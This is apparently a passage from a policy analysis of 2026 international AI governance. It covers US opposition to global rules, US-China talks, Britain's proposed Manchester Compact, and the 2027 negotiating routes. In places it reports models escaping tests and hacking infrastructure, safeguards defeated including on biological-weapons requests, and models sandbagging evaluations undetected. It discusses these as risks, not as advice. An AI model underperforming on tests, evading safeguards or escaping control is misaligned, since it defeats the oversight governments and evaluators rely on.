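The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

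The task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Outsiders will find it hard to judge how strict the government is, because the framework under which officials review new models before release is confidential. A coalition asked Trump to publish the framework in a letter of 9 September, published by the US advocacy group ARI (2026).

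### Washington's rejection of global rules

The administration rejected global governance of AI throughout the year. At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, instead offered countries "real AI sovereignty," according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This essentially means allies would buy American technology and run it under their own control.

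Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also drew parallels with climate change (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). That same day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks.

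The US government does sign international texts that suit it. On 2 September, G20 ministers, including those from China and Russia, met in North Carolina and unanimously endorsed the US-backed Carolina Principles. These encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory agencies and work closely with companies to evaluate new technology. The principles are not binding. G20 leaders were due to adopt them formally at their December summit near Miami.

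A second text from the same meeting, the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), contains voluntary promises to train workers and nothing about the dangers of frontier models. Washington's terms are therefore fairly clear: an international text should be voluntary, create no new regulator and leave American companies free to keep building.

### The argument that a slowdown would help China

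Trump gave his main reason in May, when he refused to sign an early version of his order on testing models before release. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to Newsday, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a voluntary version in June.

People who make this argument say that whichever country leads in AI will have the strongest economy and armed forces for decades. They believe China wants that lead and wouldn't stop just because the United States did. China might sign an agreement and carry on in secret, while courts, journalists and employees would make sure American companies obeyed. They conclude that a slowdown would leave an authoritarian government with the most powerful technology in the world. Sacks applies similar reasoning to domestic law. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*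 quotes him calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

The argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone but much weaker against a limit that China would also observe, because it then depends on whether inspectors could catch China cheating. That would be harder under a low compute cap than a high one.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If nobody can control it, a country gains nothing by winning the race. Many supporters of the China argument don't believe that losing control is a serious danger. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX". Someone who agrees with him has little reason to accept even a perfectly verified limit.

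The administration hasn't always put the American lead in AI first. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but the chips also help Chinese developers catch up.

### What the United States and China have discussed

Trump's diplomacy suggests he thinks some agreement with China is possible. Days after speaking at the UN, he met President Xi Jinping, and the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

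The incident channel could be useful soon. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack. In March, Chatham House (2026) recommended building such back-channels, comparing them with the "red phones" of the Cold War.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

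Earlier talks justify some caution. American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step slowed AI development, and a government could honor the nuclear agreement while still racing to build superintelligence. The new guardrails may not slow development either.

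Even so, the talks weaken the claim that China won't cooperate. A sceptic can fairly reply that a country that is behind has an incentive to join talks that might slow the leader. The best test of China's intentions would be a proposal for mutual inspections of large data centres, but neither government has announced one.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became the UK's prime minister in July, had to be persuaded to give AI its own minister in the cabinet, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico. By September he was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between the EU, the United States and China.

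Burnham promised the UN General Assembly a single set of global principles and standards, only hours after Trump had rejected any global scheme. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. His plan depends on staying close to Washington while asking it to accept the kind of global scheme Trump has rejected.

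He set out the plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. He said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for what he calls the Manchester Compact, after the city region where he used to be mayor:

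- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and malicious people can't get hold of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. According to Enikos, Britain's first task is to get the G20 to agree on technical standards. This is a sensible place to start, because engineers from rival countries can often agree on how to test something before their governments agree on how to respond to the results.

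Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who used it in 2009 to strengthen financial regulation. Brown had the advantage of a crisis that every member could already see, while AI has so far caused nothing on that scale.

### What the AI Security Institute has found

Burnham based his warning partly on advice from the AI Security Institute, and he asked it to publish the letter briefing him on the growing risks. He said AI development might soon involve little or no human work, and that AI could then improve itself in ways people might not understand or be able to control.

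The institute's earlier research shows that current methods are far from guaranteeing control. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the safeguards were improving. For some requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

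In another experiment, researchers trained models to perform below their ability in tests, and colleagues could not reliably identify which models were doing so. This matters for the compact because independent checks are of little use if a model can underperform without being detected.

These results are a year old, and both models and tests have changed since. But the institute's own testing produced one of this summer's incidents. The first guardrail, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, is therefore partly a research goal, and a government could agree to it in good faith without knowing how to achieve it.

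### An international agreement before a British law

The British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

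Britain has reasonable arguments for waiting to legislate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most frontier training happens elsewhere, so a British law would directly restrain only a small part of it. Companies might respond by moving work abroad or releasing models later in Britain. A law aimed at American companies could also annoy Trump when Burnham needs his cooperation.

But while Britain waits, the AI Security Institute can test models only because companies allow it to, and in September the White House briefly tried to delay its access. A short law requiring developers to let the institute test any frontier model before selling it in Britain would make that access more secure. It would also give other governments a working example to copy. Britain could pass the law while negotiating an international agreement, as the EU did when it passed its own law during negotiations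 on the Council of Europe's convention.

### How Washington, Beijing and the companies have responded

By early December neither the United States nor China had publicly endorsed the compact. Enikos reports that the United States had reservations, China wanted to shape the rules and members of the British government disagreed with one another. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on preventing loss of control of AI but needs American and Chinese support.

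The principle should be easy for Beijing to accept, since "always under human control" is almost the same as Burnham's wording. Independent checks will be harder, because neither power is likely to welcome foreign experts into laboratories that also matter to its armed forces. Washington could accept the compact more easily if American bodies checked American companies, and Beijing would probably want the same arrangement for its own companies. Each would then have to trust the other's inspectors, which supporters of the China argument say the two powers can't do.

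Burnham called Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November and asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Altman too. Downing Street published his questions but not their answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all accepted external evaluation in some form, so most of the compact would add little to what they have already promised elsewhere.

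### Where the compact falls short of a limit

Taken literally, the central principle would forbid any superintelligence that people couldn't control. But the four guardrails don't include a capability threshold, a cap on training compute or an authority that can order a developer to stop. Burnham described recursive self-improvement as "a dangerous tipping point", yet none of the guardrails restricts it. A company could completely automate its AI research, disclose this, let experts review its precautions and still comply with the compact.

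Britain could correct some of this through the technical standards. For example, they could require developers to be able to halt any training run within minutes, and to stop and notify governments when AI does more than an agreed share of research without human approval. Such a standard would turn "humans must retain control" into a conditional pause that inspectors could check. It would still be soft law until governments wrote it into their own legislation.

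### Japan's position

Japan supports international rules but prefers voluntary ones. Its AI law, which the Diet passed in May 2025, contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, and companies are supposed to cooperate. The law's main purpose is to promote AI research and use, where the government believes Japan has fallen behind. Japanese investors also have a lot of money at stake, since SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

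The government signed the Paris Call but wasn't among the first signatories of the September call by 21 countries. This fits its general approach of supporting evaluation and transparency while letting others demand stronger controls. It would probably accept the Manchester Compact if Britain built on the Hiroshima code instead of replacing it.

Security concerns make a stricter agreement difficult for Japan. It relies on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to press for a limit that Washington opposes. It also has particular reason to distrust China, which restricted exports of goods with military uses to Japan in January 2026 during a dispute over Taiwan. But if the United States and China agreed on a limit, Japan would have little reason to stay out, and its control of photoresists would make it valuable in enforcing the limit.

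### The routes open in 2027

Governments will have several chances to discuss an agreement in 2027, and each has a different weakness.

| Route | Host in 2027 | Does China take part? | Main obstacle to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | United States | No | The US government sets the agenda |
| G20 | United Kingdom | Yes | Every member has to accept the text |
| International AI summit | Switzerland | Yes | Declarations have become less concerned with safety |
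| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Yes | No published plan to limit development |

The G7's advantage is that its members trust one another and control much of the chip supply chain. Under an American presidency of the group, it could make progress on cybersecurity, shared testing and access to US models. But it is the least promising place to propose a limit, because Trump's officials can leave the subject off the agenda.

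Britain will control the G20's agenda but will inherit the Carolina Principles. The principles needn't prevent the compact, because existing bodies such as the AI Security Institute could do the checking without a new regulator. But a member opposed to compulsory inspections could point out that every G20 government has just endorsed a lighter approach. The G20 can adopt a text without the United States, as it did when Washington boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit, but an AI agreement reached that way would leave out the companies that matter most.

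The international AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration focused heavily on safety. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 instead stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk describes as close to the Trump administration's views. The Swiss hosts could return the focus to safety, but nothing in the summit's format makes governments keep their promises.

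The four routes could support one another. The United States and China could agree on the terms of inspections, Britain could then propose those terms to the G20, and the Swiss summit could open them to everyone else. Without an agreement between the United States and China, the other meetings can still improve testing and incident reporting, but they can't produce a limit that covers the leading developers.

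### Gains and costs of a wider membership

The strongest reason to include China is to answer the main American objection, which is that a limit agreed only by the G7 and the EU would leave Chinese developers free to continue. No US government is likely to accept such a limit. The G20 also includes India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which matter for their engineers, memory-chip factories and planned data centres respectively. If these countries stayed outside the agreement, a company could move there to escape the rules.

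But each extra member makes agreement harder. In the G20, Russia would have a say over the text, and governments with no frontier developers might demand money or technology in return for their support. Negotiators usually respond by removing whatever any member dislikes. The change in tone between Bletchley and New Delhi had more to do with American politics than with the number of participants, but a larger group still gives opponents more chances to weaken a text.

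Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing systems led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt trade, while new global bodies might achieve little. Competing systems would be worse for a limit on superintelligence, because each side would treat the other's progress as a reason to hurry. A weak global body would at least keep both sides talking, though it could also give governments an excuse to do nothing more.

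The G20 is also missing two important suppliers. The Netherlands isn't a member, but the EU is, and Britain could invite the Dutch as guests. Including Taiwan would be much harder, because China doesn't recognise its government and would object. A G20 agreement would need a separate arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, like its existing one for nuclear inspections.
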